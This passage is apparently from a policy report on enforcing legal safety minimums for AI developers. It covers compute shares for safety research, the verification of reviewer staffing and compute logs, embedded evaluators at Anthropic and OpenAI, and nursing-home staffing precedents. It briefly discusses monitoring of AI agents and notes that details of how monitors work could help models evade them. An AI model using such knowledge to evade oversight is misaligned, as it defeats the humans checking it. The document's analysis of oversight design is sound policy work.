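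The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to draw the line, partly because the company knows much more about its own research than the regulator does, and partly because the line is unclear to everyone.

### Publication as a substitute for classification

It proposes counting computing toward the minimum only if the work produces public code and public results. An inspector would then only have to check that the material was public, not judge whether the work was safety research. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would bear the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

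Companies could withhold code in categories approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. To withhold anything else, researchers would apply to an outside auditor case by case. The auditor would see the complete records of the work and would have instructions to make sure any progress on capabilities was made public. The safety minimum would start near 5 percent and rise only once this arrangement was producing useful safety research and not too much capability research. The starting level is deliberately low so that little would be lost if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities.

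A publication requirement discourages cheating less than it first appears to. Suppose an experiment to improve a model's capabilities uses $10 million of compute, and the result is worth $30 million to the company if it stays secret but $5 million if every rival can read it. A company free to use its compute as it likes would not run that experiment and publish the result. Under a legal minimum, the company has to spend the $10 million on published work anyway. If a real safety experiment would be worth only $1 million to the company, the capability experiment is still the better choice. Publication reduces the reward for cheating from $30 million to $5 million but does not eliminate it. The remaining reward would be largest for work that rivals can read but not use, such as fixing a weakness peculiar to the company's own models.

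Mandatory publication can also lower the quality of the research. A company that must release everything may keep its latest models and production code out of its safety experiments, since using them would give away its methods. Its researchers would then study older or simpler systems and might miss problems that appear only in the newest ones. The AI Futures Project recognizes this tradeoff and says it is unsure of the best arrangement. Allowing more redactions would make the research more relevant, but an auditor would then have to make the kind of judgment calls that publication was meant to avoid.

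The group considers another design about as promising, in which companies would keep their safety research private and outside auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety. The auditors would also estimate how much a company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models, and the government would adjust the minimum accordingly. This design suits secret work on frontier models much better, but it depends on auditors who can value research that nobody has applied yet, which even the researchers may struggle to do.

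Publication suits experiments much better than the daily monitoring of a company's systems. Monitoring records contain customers' conversations and internal business information, and a detailed account of how a monitor works would help people or models evade it. Yet monitoring is closer to oversight than most research, and it can use a lot of compute. If the law counted monitoring, a company with OpenAI's estimated overhead could meet a 5 percent minimum by monitoring a quarter of its computing, without doing any safety research. The company would get no credit for monitoring if the law counted only published research, and it might be tempted to cut its monitoring.

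Separate requirements for research and monitoring would be better. The law could set a minimum share of compute or budget for research, with publication as the main check, and a coverage rule for monitoring, such as a duty to screen every action an agent takes on internal systems. Because a coverage rule doesn't need a percentage of compute, it would not penalize a company for finding a cheaper monitor that works just as well.

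### Who gives up the compute

Any compute a developer moves to safety research has to come from another use. In a preprint, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the starting scenario, 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

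The scenario covers an 18-month "takeoff" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control over AI during those 18 months if nothing changes. That number comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and is a judgment about a hypothetical future, not a measurement.

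Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the danger at any later moment by multiplying it by e^(−*S*). The stock grows each month by 0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)), where *s* is the safety share of compute. At a 5 percent share, half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, and the other half comes from dedicated compute, with diminishing returns. Raising the share from 5 to 14.8 percent nearly triples the compute but speeds up learning by only about 36 percent. After 18 months, *S* is about 2.1 instead of 1.55, so the danger is about 43 percent lower.

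The total danger over the whole period is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). With a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, *H* falls from 1.39 to 0.86 and the probability falls from 75 to about 58 percent. In the model, this reduces customers' share of compute from 45 to 35.2 percent. Gan values their service by the square root of the compute they receive, so they lose about 11.5 percent of its value during the takeoff.

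Spending the safety compute early does more good for the same loss to customers. The best schedule that Gan tested starts with more than a third of all compute going to safety and falls to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. It lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent. Early knowledge protects everything that comes later, and customers lose less when compute is diverted early because the models are weaker and there is less compute in total. A much simpler schedule, which starts at 25.8 percent and switches once to 5 percent, lowers the probability to 52 percent, so a statute that set only two numbers could capture most of the benefit.

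This can be reconciled with the AI Futures Project's advice to start low and raise the minimum later, if the low minimum comes before the takeoff. A government could spend the next year or two learning how to classify, publish and audit safety research with the minimum set at 5 percent, and have a much higher minimum ready for when AI begins to automate its own development. If it began the pilot only then, it would lose the months in which, on this model, safety research is worth the most.

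The compute could also come from capability research. Halving the research share in the model delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months, because compute keeps growing and the company partly catches up. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will eventually free up. Taking the compute from customers is a smaller sacrifice than slowing research if most of those chips can serve customers afterwards, and a larger one otherwise.

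Whether extra safety compute should come from capability research also depends on how much compute that research already uses. Gan finds that it should once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, since a large research program slows down less when it loses a percentage point. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. The margin is thin, because the figure falls to about 66 percent without free users, and that still includes safety research and the company's ordinary internal use of Claude.

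A safety minimum by itself lets the company choose where the compute comes from. A developer competing with others would presumably protect its capability research and take the chips from its customers or free users. A legislature that wanted the compute to come from capability research would have to add a limit on that research or a minimum for external inference.

The percentages in the model are very sensitive to its assumptions. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the front-loaded schedule lowers it to about 14 percent. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, existing research protects less, so the starting risk rises to 98 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to about 97 percent. The productivity estimate in the main scenario comes from another judgment by the AI Futures Project, which Gan takes to mean that a 12-month pause would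 cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The model also covers a single developer and assumes that its rivals do not react.

Gan's most important assumption for a drafter is that a regulator can see how a company uses its compute and can enforce the shares. Even then, the regulator may have to choose a rule without knowing how safety research works. In Gan's tests of such rules, uncertainty about the research's productivity has little effect, but not knowing whether it also speeds up capabilities raises risk by up to about six percentage points at the same loss to customers. The model can therefore support the claim that timing matters and that someone has to pay, but it can't establish whether 14.8 percent is the right number for a legislature to set.

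### What health insurers did with a spending minimum

American health insurers have lived with a mandatory spending share since 2011. Under the Affordable Care Act, an insurer must spend at least 80 percent of its premiums on medical claims and improving the quality of care if it sells to individuals and small employers, or 85 percent if it sells to large employers. The result is known as the medical loss ratio:

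(medical claims + quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − taxes and fees)

An insurer that falls short must pay the difference back to its customers. Suppose it collects $100 million after taxes and fees, pays $74 million in claims and spends $3 million on quality improvement. Its ratio is 77 percent, so with an 80 percent minimum it owes $3 million in rebates. Insurers paid about $1.1 billion in rebates in 2012, the first year, and about $2.5 billion in 2020.

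The medical loss ratio rule for US health insurers sets a percentage with a formula, annual reports and an automatic payment, and it has been in force for well over a decade. Congress had the state insurance commissioners' association draft the definitions before the rule took effect. The calculation now averages three years so that one bad flu season doesn't distort it, and insurers with very few customers are presumed to comply because their claims vary too much from year to year. An AI law could use similar features for a developer whose largest training run falls in one quarter.

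Most of the trouble has been over what counts as "quality improvement." A program to keep patients from returning to the hospital counts, but an activity meant mainly to control costs does not. The insurer in the example would owe no rebate if it could reclassify $3 million of office expenses as quality improvement. In 2018 the federal health department let insurers claim a flat 0.8 percent of premiums for quality improvement instead of itemizing it, but a federal court set that option aside in 2021. The department later tightened the rules on bonuses to doctors and hospitals after finding that some insurers were using the bonuses to pay out surplus premiums they would otherwise have had to rebate.

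The disputed category is small for insurers because nearly all of the numerator is claims, which are documented by bills from outside doctors and hospitals. For an AI developer, the disputed category would be the entire numerator, and the company would usually be both the supplier and the user of the compute. A flat allowance like the 0.8 percent would defeat the purpose of the minimum. The insurance rule is far easier to audit than a minimum for AI developers would be, and regulators still took years to close its gaps.

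The evidence on its effects is not very encouraging either. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, compared insurers that were below the minimum when the rule took effect with those that already met it. Claims rose almost one-for-one with the shortfall, by about 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market, and premiums did not change. Insurers reached the ratio by paying out more, rather than by charging less as Congress had hoped, and the extra spending could mean more care or just higher prices for the same care. The rule also gives an insurer little reason to resist rising costs, because the 20 percent it can keep grows with the total.

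An AI developer could also reach its share by using more compute than its safety research needs. It could run an experiment on a thousand chips that needed only a hundred, or repeat old experiments on larger models without learning much. Publication would expose the most obvious waste, but a law that requires only spending and publication would not forbid it. The risk grows with the size of the minimum. A company that has to increase its safety compute sixfold within a year will run out of good experiments and researchers long before it runs out of chips. This is a reason to raise the required share in steps, and perhaps to let a company give its unused safety compute to outside researchers who have good ideas but too few chips to test them.

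Such a transfer could also replace the insurers' rebate, since an AI developer has no obvious group of customers to repay. The developer should have to transfer compute, however, rather than pay what the missing compute would cost. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. A developer with similar returns would often rather pay a dollar than give up a dollar's worth of compute, so the minimum would become a modest tax on noncompliance. If the law allowed payment instead, the charge would have to be well above the cost of the missing compute and rise with the value of that compute to the developer.

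## Verifying staff, spending and compute

Outsiders learned that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute because people who knew about it talked to a reporter. An inspector enforcing a legal minimum can't wait for leaks. She needs records that the company already keeps, and evidence the company doesn't control to check them against. This is easy to arrange for staff. Spending is harder to verify because the same people and buildings often serve several purposes. For compute, she can get good evidence of how much a company used, but much weaker evidence of what it was used for.

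### What nursing homes file

Nursing homes in the United States used to report their own staffing for a short period around their annual inspection, and the government rarely audited the figures. Since July 2016 they have had to file payroll-based staffing data with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programs, through a system called the Payroll-Based Journal.

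CMS's *Electronic Staffing Data Submission Payroll-Based Journal Long-Term Care Facility Policy Manual* (2025) explains that every quarter, a nursing home must file the job category and daily paid hours of each member of its care staff. The home lists staff by ID number, without names, and must include contractors and agency staff.

Several of the rules give up some accuracy to make the data easier to check. The journal counts paid hours, so a salaried nurse who works ten hours but is paid for eight is recorded as working eight. The home must also deduct half an hour for a meal from every full shift, even if the nurse worked through it. CMS's *Electronic Staffing Data Submission Payroll-Based Journal (PBJ) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that payroll records can't show how much of a break someone spent eating.

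CMS measures staffing per resident, so it needs the number of residents. Since April 2018 it has calculated this from the medical assessments that nursing homes file separately, according to CMS's *Staffing Data Submission Payroll Based Journal (PBJ)*. A home that fails to record discharges will appear to have more residents than it does, and so look understaffed, which gives it a reason to keep the count accurate.

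In an audit, a CMS contractor asks the home for its records and compares them with what the home filed. The home fails if the hours differ significantly or it doesn't provide the documents. Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Peels Back Curtain on Why Providers Receive PBJ Audits* (2018) reported that a difference of more than 4 percent could count as significant, and that CMS presumed homes with significant discrepancies to have low staffing. For the team of 960 AI reviewers in the earlier worked example, 4 percent is about 38 people.

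### What the payroll data revealed

In *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (2019), Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski analyzed a year of the new data. They found that staffing varied a lot from day to day and fell on weekends. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), the results cover over 15,000 homes, and more than half of these reached the staffing level CMS expected, given how sick their residents were, on less than 20 percent of days.

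The payroll data also showed lower staffing than the homes' own earlier reports. Grabowski thought this was partly because the new figures came from payroll and partly because homes had more staff than usual around inspections. The daily data show staffing rising for an inspection and returning to normal once the inspectors leave. An AI developer could easily add staff to a night shift for an inspection in the same way, so a regulator should collect staffing data all year.

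Payroll data still contain many errors. The health department's inspector general checked the hours that homes reported for registered nurses in March 2024. HHS OIG's *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026) estimates that homes lacked proper support for about 5 percent of those hours, spread over 42 percent of the nurses. According to LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, some homes reported hours that nobody worked, while others left out hours that staff did work. Individual records were therefore often wrong, but the total was much more accurate. Data of this quality would reliably show that a developer had 60 reviewers instead of 100, but not that it had 97.

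Someone also has to compare the data with the legal minimum. Nursing homes must generally have a registered nurse for at least eight hours a day. But PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds CMS Staffing Data Use Falls Short* (2025) explains that CMS flagged only homes that reported no registered nurse hours. A home that reported two hours a day would not have been flagged.

### Payroll data for AI reviewers

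An AI developer could file almost the same information as a nursing home, listing review tasks instead of nursing jobs. A home that files several contract workers under one ID fails its audit and can't ask for reconsideration. A similar rule would stop a developer from reporting "outsourced review team, 4,000 hours" without showing who did the work. Each reviewer should keep the same ID across companies, because an outsourcing firm might otherwise bill two developers for the same hours of that person's work.

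By default, a nursing home reports all of a person's hours under their main role, even if they sometimes help with other things. Under that rule, an AI reviewer could spend two hours a day on product work and still have the whole day counted as review. CMS is stricter about care workers who also cook and clean. The home may report only the hours they spend on care, such as 5.5 hours of a 7.5-hour day. The stricter rule is a better model for AI companies, where people often do several jobs.

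CMS counts nurses' hours only if they work on site, because they have to be available to care for residents. A reviewer can pause an agent from home, so this requirement would add little for AI. The journal records hours per day but not the time of day, which matters a great deal for AI. Six reviewers on eight-hour day shifts supply 48 hours, enough to keep two people on duty around the clock, so the daily total would not show that nobody was there at night. A developer should therefore have to report when each shift began and ended.

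AI companies can also provide evidence that nursing homes can't, because their review software can record when a person opened a case, how long it stayed open and what she decided. If payroll shows 4,000 paid hours in a week but the software shows 1,500 hours of activity, the inspector should ask how staff spent the other 2,500. A reviewer who clicks through cases without reading them would still appear active in these records, and only the planted cases discussed earlier would be likely to expose her.

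### Shared salaries and audited accounts

Payroll records can also prove what a company paid its staff, but a spending minimum depends on how much of that pay was for oversight. If an engineer earns $400,000 and spends one day a week on monitoring, $80,000 of her salary should count. The company could get that fraction from timesheets, a manager's estimate or the engineer's job description, and these might differ widely. American universities face the same problem when they charge salaries to federal research grants. They must support those charges with records of the work people did, and an advance budget estimate isn't enough by itself. An AI law could apply the same rule to the salaries a developer counts as oversight spending.

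Shared costs such as rent and management are harder to verify because there is no single correct way to divide them. Suppose oversight staff are 10 percent of a company's employees but take up 4 percent of its offices. On $200 million of rent, their share is $20 million by headcount and $8 million by floor space. Both methods are defensible, so the law should choose one and stop companies from switching to whichever favors them. It could instead exclude shared costs altogether, which would be simpler and lead to fewer disputes.

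A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must have its annual accounts audited by a registered accounting firm. The audit is decent evidence of total spending, but the auditor looks for errors big enough to mislead investors. At a company with $20 billion in revenue, the auditor might treat errors below $100 million as too small to matter. The company could then overstate a $150 million oversight budget by $60 million and still receive a clean audit opinion. Enforcing a spending minimum therefore requires a separate statement of oversight costs, with its own audit and a much smaller margin of error.

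Even an accurate spending figure may not show how much oversight capacity a developer has. LeadingAge's *OIG Explores Nursing Home Use of Medicaid Payments for Direct Care Compensation* summarizes a federal review of 26 nursing homes. Between 2018 and 2021, 17 of them increased the share of their Medicaid money spent on pay for direct care staff, but nursing hours per resident fell at 12 of those 17. Rising wages could produce this pattern, and AI reviewers' wages could rise quickly if every developer had to hire them at once. Inspectors should therefore check hours as well as spending.

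### How much compute, and for whom

On a large computing cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips. Its log typically records who started each job, how many chips it used, and when it began and ended. A company can show where its compute went by adding up the chip-hours for each project.

Because the company produces this log, an inspector should first check that nothing is missing. A company with 50,000 chips has about 109 million chip-hours in a 91-day quarter. If the logged jobs and idle time add up to only 98 million, a tenth of the compute is unaccounted for, which is twice the amount the company would have to spend on safety under a 5 percent minimum. She can check the total against the cloud provider's invoices for rented chips, and against purchase records and electricity bills for chips the company owns. She also needs data on how busy the chips were, because a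 job can reserve a thousand chips for a week and barely use them.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules for what to include in a model's total cost or compute. The rules are meant for laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute, since such laws give developers a reason to report low figures. The main principle is to count everything a developer uses in making a model, including abandoned versions and the generation of training data. The paper uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, as an example of incomplete counting. Its reported direct development costs of under $6 million left out the cost of R1, the more powerful model from which V3 learned.

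A minimum safety share gives companies the same incentive to report a low total. A company that does 4 units of safety work out of 100 misses a 5 percent minimum, but if it can leave 25 units of failed experiments out of the total, its share rises to 5.3 percent and it passes. Casper and colleagues would require an itemized report that an auditor can check, including the reasons for every estimate and exemption. They would also check cost and compute against each other. For example, a developer that pays to use another company's model may not know how much compute that took, but the invoice shows the cost.

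Casper and colleagues' principles would need some additions before they could support a minimum standard for oversight. Their definition of development excludes human labor and operations, so a total based on it would leave out reviewers' pay and much of the compute for monitoring models in use.

Once an inspector trusts the compute total, she can often use network and power data to tell training from inference without reading any code. A large training run usually links thousands of chips for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Serving customers involves many short, separate jobs, and the load rises and falls with the customers' working day.

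Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, complicates verification because the model makes huge numbers of attempts at practice tasks, and each attempt is technically inference. To check that a developer meets a minimum share of external inference, the inspector therefore has to establish who received the output.

Billing records can help an inspector check how many chips a developer needs to serve its customers. Suppose a developer reports that 100,000 chips serve customers, and its billing records show 6 trillion tokens a day. The inspector tests the same model and finds that one chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, or about 86 million a day. At that rate, serving customers takes only about 69,000 chips. The other 31,000 may be spare capacity for busy hours or may be used for something else, and the developer should have to account for them.

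Researchers have also proposed building some of these checks into the chips. In one design, a chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is working on. Inspectors can later test whether the company's declared training runs would have produced it. Other designs would give chips a tamper-resistant counter of their operations, or make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast chips exchange data with each other.

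Chip monitoring would be most useful where inspectors can't enter the building or can't trust the logs, such as between rival countries. A domestic regulator with a legal right to inspect records and interview staff needs it less. Chip monitoring also depends on security features that many chips already in use may lack, and it can't show why someone ran a job.

### Checking what counts as safety work

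A safety experiment and a capability experiment can use the same chips, code and model, so an inspector can't distinguish them using meters and network data. The inspector has to read the project documents and ask someone who understands the research. Casper and colleagues face this problem because they would let developers exempt work done only to reduce risks to society. They would require a rigorous written justification for each exemption and would not exempt work that also makes the model more capable. A regulator could use the same test to decide what counts toward a safety minimum.

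Reviewers couldn't read the documents for every job, but a random sample would be enough to catch large errors. Suppose a developer reports a safety share of 5.5 percent against a minimum of 5 percent. Outside researchers examine 200 randomly chosen hours of safety compute and decide that 30 of them, or 15 percent, belonged to capability work. The true error rate is then probably between about 11 and 21 percent, which puts the corrected safety share between about 4.4 and 4.9 percent, below the minimum.

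This calculation assumes that the outside researchers can classify the work correctly. If two of them often disagree about the same project, the developer has a reasonable defense, and the regulator shouldn't treat a shortfall of half a percentage point as a violation. Where publication is practical, this is a good argument for replacing the classification with a check that the developer published the research.

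### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Evaluators need long and fairly free access to a company to check its research. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture. In October it gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had already reviewed several of the company's reports on its models' risks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use. Employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

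METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Another evaluator, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

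With this access, METR could probably find out whether a review team was badly understaffed, but its job is to assess risk, and nobody has asked it to certify a number of reviewers or a share of compute. Confidentiality could also be a problem, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute as an example of commercially sensitive information the company can't share publicly. An evaluator could avoid much of this problem by publishing only whether the company met the minimum, or only the percentage, which doesn't reveal how many chips the company has.

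Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but METR is there because Anthropic invited it, while bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't choose or remove them.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies the internal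 workings of models, will help monitor training.

These projects are useful, but none of them audits OpenAI's staff or compute. They also have end dates, and staffing can change once inspectors leave, as it has in nursing homes.

The assessors also have limited access to employees. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

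Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. Under the conditions he quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. For example, if a reviewer told Apollo that the night shift had been empty for a month and Apollo had no shift records, it might be able to publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. A regulator that relied on evaluators for staffing data would need to give them a right to the records.

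### Who pays the auditor

An evaluator who depends on the developer for money has a reason to be lenient. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A group of evaluators went further in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have any other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture probably meets Anthropic's criteria, because it is too large to depend on one customer, but it seems to fail the open letter's test. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

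Financial auditors also take money from the companies they audit, so being paid by a developer can't by itself disqualify an evaluator. But US law bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the same client and requires a new lead partner on each company's audit at least every five years. AI evaluators have no comparable rules. A regulator could go further by choosing each developer's evaluator and paying it from a fee on all developers, so that a company couldn't replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one.

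### Whistleblowers

No log would show that a manager told staff to relabel capability projects as safety work, but an employee may know. The AI Futures Project thinks protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough to verify compute shares if the penalties for cheating were harsh, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access as well.

Whistleblowers are better at exposing a deliberate lie than at measuring a shortfall. Even the people who exposed the Superalignment team's shortage disagreed about when it began. Few employees can see how the whole company uses compute. Many also own shares in the company and could lose a lot of money by speaking up. The US securities regulator addresses a similar problem by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. An AI regulator could do the same and use each tip to decide which records to demand.

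This works only if employees can speak in confidence. OpenAI's rule for people outside the approved list makes Apollo a poor channel for complaints about OpenAI.

### The regulator's own staff

A government that sets minimums for developers also needs enough staff of its own to check that developers meet them. Even with a decade of experience, CMS relies on a contractor to audit payroll data. HHS OIG recommended that CMS require the contractor to verify whether nursing homes had fixed the problems found in earlier audits.

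The shortage of inspectors would be worst for the hardest checks. Ordinary auditors can compare payrolls, invoices and shift records after some training. Checking job logs takes engineers who understand large computing clusters, who are expensive but not especially rare. Classifying research takes people who could earn far more at a frontier developer. A new agency could therefore begin enforcing a staffing minimum long before it could enforce a requirement to spend a set share of compute on safety. It could hire specialists with fees from developers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with fees from its licensees, or borrow university researchers for a few weeks a year to review samples.

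The following ranking is a judgment about how easily an outside inspector with full access to the relevant records could verify each claim today. It starts with the easiest.

| Claim | Best available evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "These people were on the payroll" | Payroll, tax and bank records | They may have done other work |
| "Reviewers can pause an agent" | A live test of their accounts | Managers may discourage them from doing it |
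| "We used this much compute in total" | Cloud invoices, chip purchases and electricity bills | The company may leave out a subsidiary's chips |
| "Two reviewers were on duty all night" | Shift records matched with activity in the review software | They may have approved cases without reading them |
| "This much compute served outside customers" | Bills and token counts, checked against a test of the model | A customer may be selling the output back |
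| "We spent this much on oversight" | Timesheets and a separate audit of oversight costs | Shared costs depend on the method of division |
| "This share of compute went to safety research" | Job logs and expert review of a random sample | Experts may disagree about mixed projects |
| "Their review was effective" | Planted cases and later incidents | Real violations may be harder to spot than planted ones |

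## Whether a regulator has the power to set the number

An inspector can count a developer's reviewers but still needs a lawful number to compare the count with. If a legislature writes "100 reviewers" into a statute, a company can challenge the number only under a higher law, such as the constitution. American courts require little more than a rational basis for ordinary economic legislation, so the number can be a compromise between two committees. If the statute instead requires "sufficient" reviewers and an agency interprets that as 100, the agency has to show that the statute gave it the power to set a number and that it had good reasons for choosing that one.

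New York's legislature itself set a minimum staffing level for nursing homes in 2021. London Business News' *Trial Attorney David Oddo on the cost of nursing home neglect* describes the law, which requires an average of 3.5 hours of care per resident per day, with penalties of $2,000 a day. A home can't use a staff shortage as a defense if it could have foreseen and planned for it. The state issued its first fines five years later, in 2026. They now exceed $8 million across 45 homes, though roughly half of the state's 600 homes fall short of the requirement.

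A state that did this for AI developers should also expect a federal challenge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to contest state AI laws.

### The federal nursing-home minimums

The federal government tried to do by regulation what New York did by statute. Nearly all nursing homes take money from Medicare or Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, and so must follow federal staffing law. Since 1987 that law has required each home to provide round-the-clock nursing "sufficient to meet the nursing needs of its residents" and to use a registered nurse for "at least 8 consecutive hours a day, 7 days a week." In a separate provision, Congress let the health secretary add other requirements for residents' health and safety that the secretary finds necessary.

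For decades, officials declined to define "sufficient" nursing home staffing as a ratio. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk recounts the refusals in *American Health Care Association v. Kennedy* (2025), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. In 1974 the government thought homes differed too much for a single ratio, and in 1980 it thought the evidence was too thin. Congress ordered a study of ratios in 1990. The health department finished it ten years late and advised against setting ratios yet. In 2016 CMS refused again, partly because it feared that homes would hire only up to the minimum.

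In May 2024, CMS changed course and required 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides. It also required a registered nurse on site at all hours. A home with 100 residents would have needed 348 hours of nursing a day, or about 44 eight-hour shifts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s HHS Withdraws Appeal in Nursing Home Staffing Rule Case* (2025), the health department estimated that homes would have to hire 12,000 registered nurses and more than 77,000 aides.

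A study that CMS commissioned for the rule found that nursing homes with more staff gave better care, but it found no staffing level at which quality stopped improving or below which it collapsed.

### The rulings in Texas and Iowa

The Texas court struck down both requirements in April 2025. Kacsmaryk reasoned that Congress had chosen eight hours a day for the registered nurse and the agency had changed that to 24. CMS answered that 24 hours is "at least" eight, as the statute requires. He read those words as allowing homes to exceed eight hours but not allowing the agency to require it. Under the agency's reading, a home that employed a nurse for eight hours a day would comply with the statute and still break the law. He also held that a general power over health and safety can't override a specific provision on the same subject.

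The judge rejected the 3.48-hour minimum for a different reason. Congress had tied staffing to residents' "nursing needs," but CMS said its minimums applied regardless of a home's mix of residents. A home full of stroke patients would have had the same minimum as one whose residents mostly needed help getting dressed. In his view, the agency had removed a factor that Congress told it to consider. He thought CMS could probably have told homes how to analyze their residents' needs. His objection to the 3.48 hours is the weaker part of the ruling because, as CMS pointed out, a home with sicker residents could still have been required to provide more than the minimum.

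Ten weeks later, in *State of Kansas v. Kennedy* (2025), Judge Leonard Strand of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa reached the same result for partly different reasons. Twenty states and several nursing-home groups had sued. Strand agreed with the earlier ruling's reasoning on the registered nurse requirement but not on the 3.48 hours. He held that an agency may put a number on a general directive. For example, Congress had required only that meals meet residents' dietary needs, yet the Supreme Court had cited with approval a CMS rule requiring dietitians to have 900 hours of supervised practice.

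Strand struck down the 3.48 hours anyway, under the major questions doctrine. The doctrine requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress, and a plausible reading of general words isn't enough. He first asked whether the case was extraordinary. Several facts suggested that it was. The rule would cost about $43 billion and might force homes to close, thirty-eight states already had their own standards, and Congress had never set minimum ratios. But CMS had relied on a broad power that it used often, and the Supreme Court hadn't mentioned the doctrine when CMS used the same power to require COVID-19 vaccination for health workers.

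Strand called this a complex picture but decided that the case was extraordinary. The regulator therefore needed clear permission to fix staffing levels, and a power to add other necessary requirements didn't provide it. He left in place each home's duty to assess what resources its residents need and states' duty to report how much of their Medicaid payments goes to care workers' pay.

### Congress's delay and the repeal

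The government appealed both rulings, then asked the courts to dismiss its appeals. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal in *American Health Care Association v. Kennedy* (2025) on September 19, and the Eighth Circuit dismissed the appeal in *State of Kansas et al v. Kennedy* (2025) on October 3. No appeals court reviewed the reasoning in either ruling, so other judges may consider it but don't have to follow it.

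By then Congress had barred CMS from enforcing the minimums until September 30, 2034, in a law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) removed them from the regulations with effect from February 2, 2026, and invited comments only after the decision. CMS cited the delay, the rulings and the shortage of nurses in rural and tribal areas, and also said that the minimums didn't follow from the best reading of the statute. (Its notice describes the Texas ruling as relying on the major questions doctrine, which Kacsmaryk expressly declined to reach.) The minimums never bound any home, because the earliest deadline for meeting them was May 2026.

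Nursing homes must still assess their resources, according to VHCA's *CMS Issues Rule Repealing Minimum Staffing Mandate*. In November 2026 CMS proposed to drop the reports on care workers' pay, according to Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Proposes Rule to Reduce Nursing Home and Health Care Burdens* (2026). National Law Review's *CMS Wants to End Certain COVID Requirements* explains that the proposal would also change how representatives of care staff take part in the assessment. Udoma (2026) reports in *CT members of Congress push to reinstate minimum staffing rule* that several Democrats want Congress itself to enact the 2024 staffing minimums. That would remove the doubt about the agency's authority, though one of the bill's supporters expects it to be hard to pass.

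### Which steps apply to AI

If Congress required developers to keep "at least two human reviewers" on duty and gave an agency general power over AI safety, the agency couldn't raise the number to ten under either judge's reasoning. A low number in a statute could therefore be worse than none, unless the statute also lets the agency increase it.

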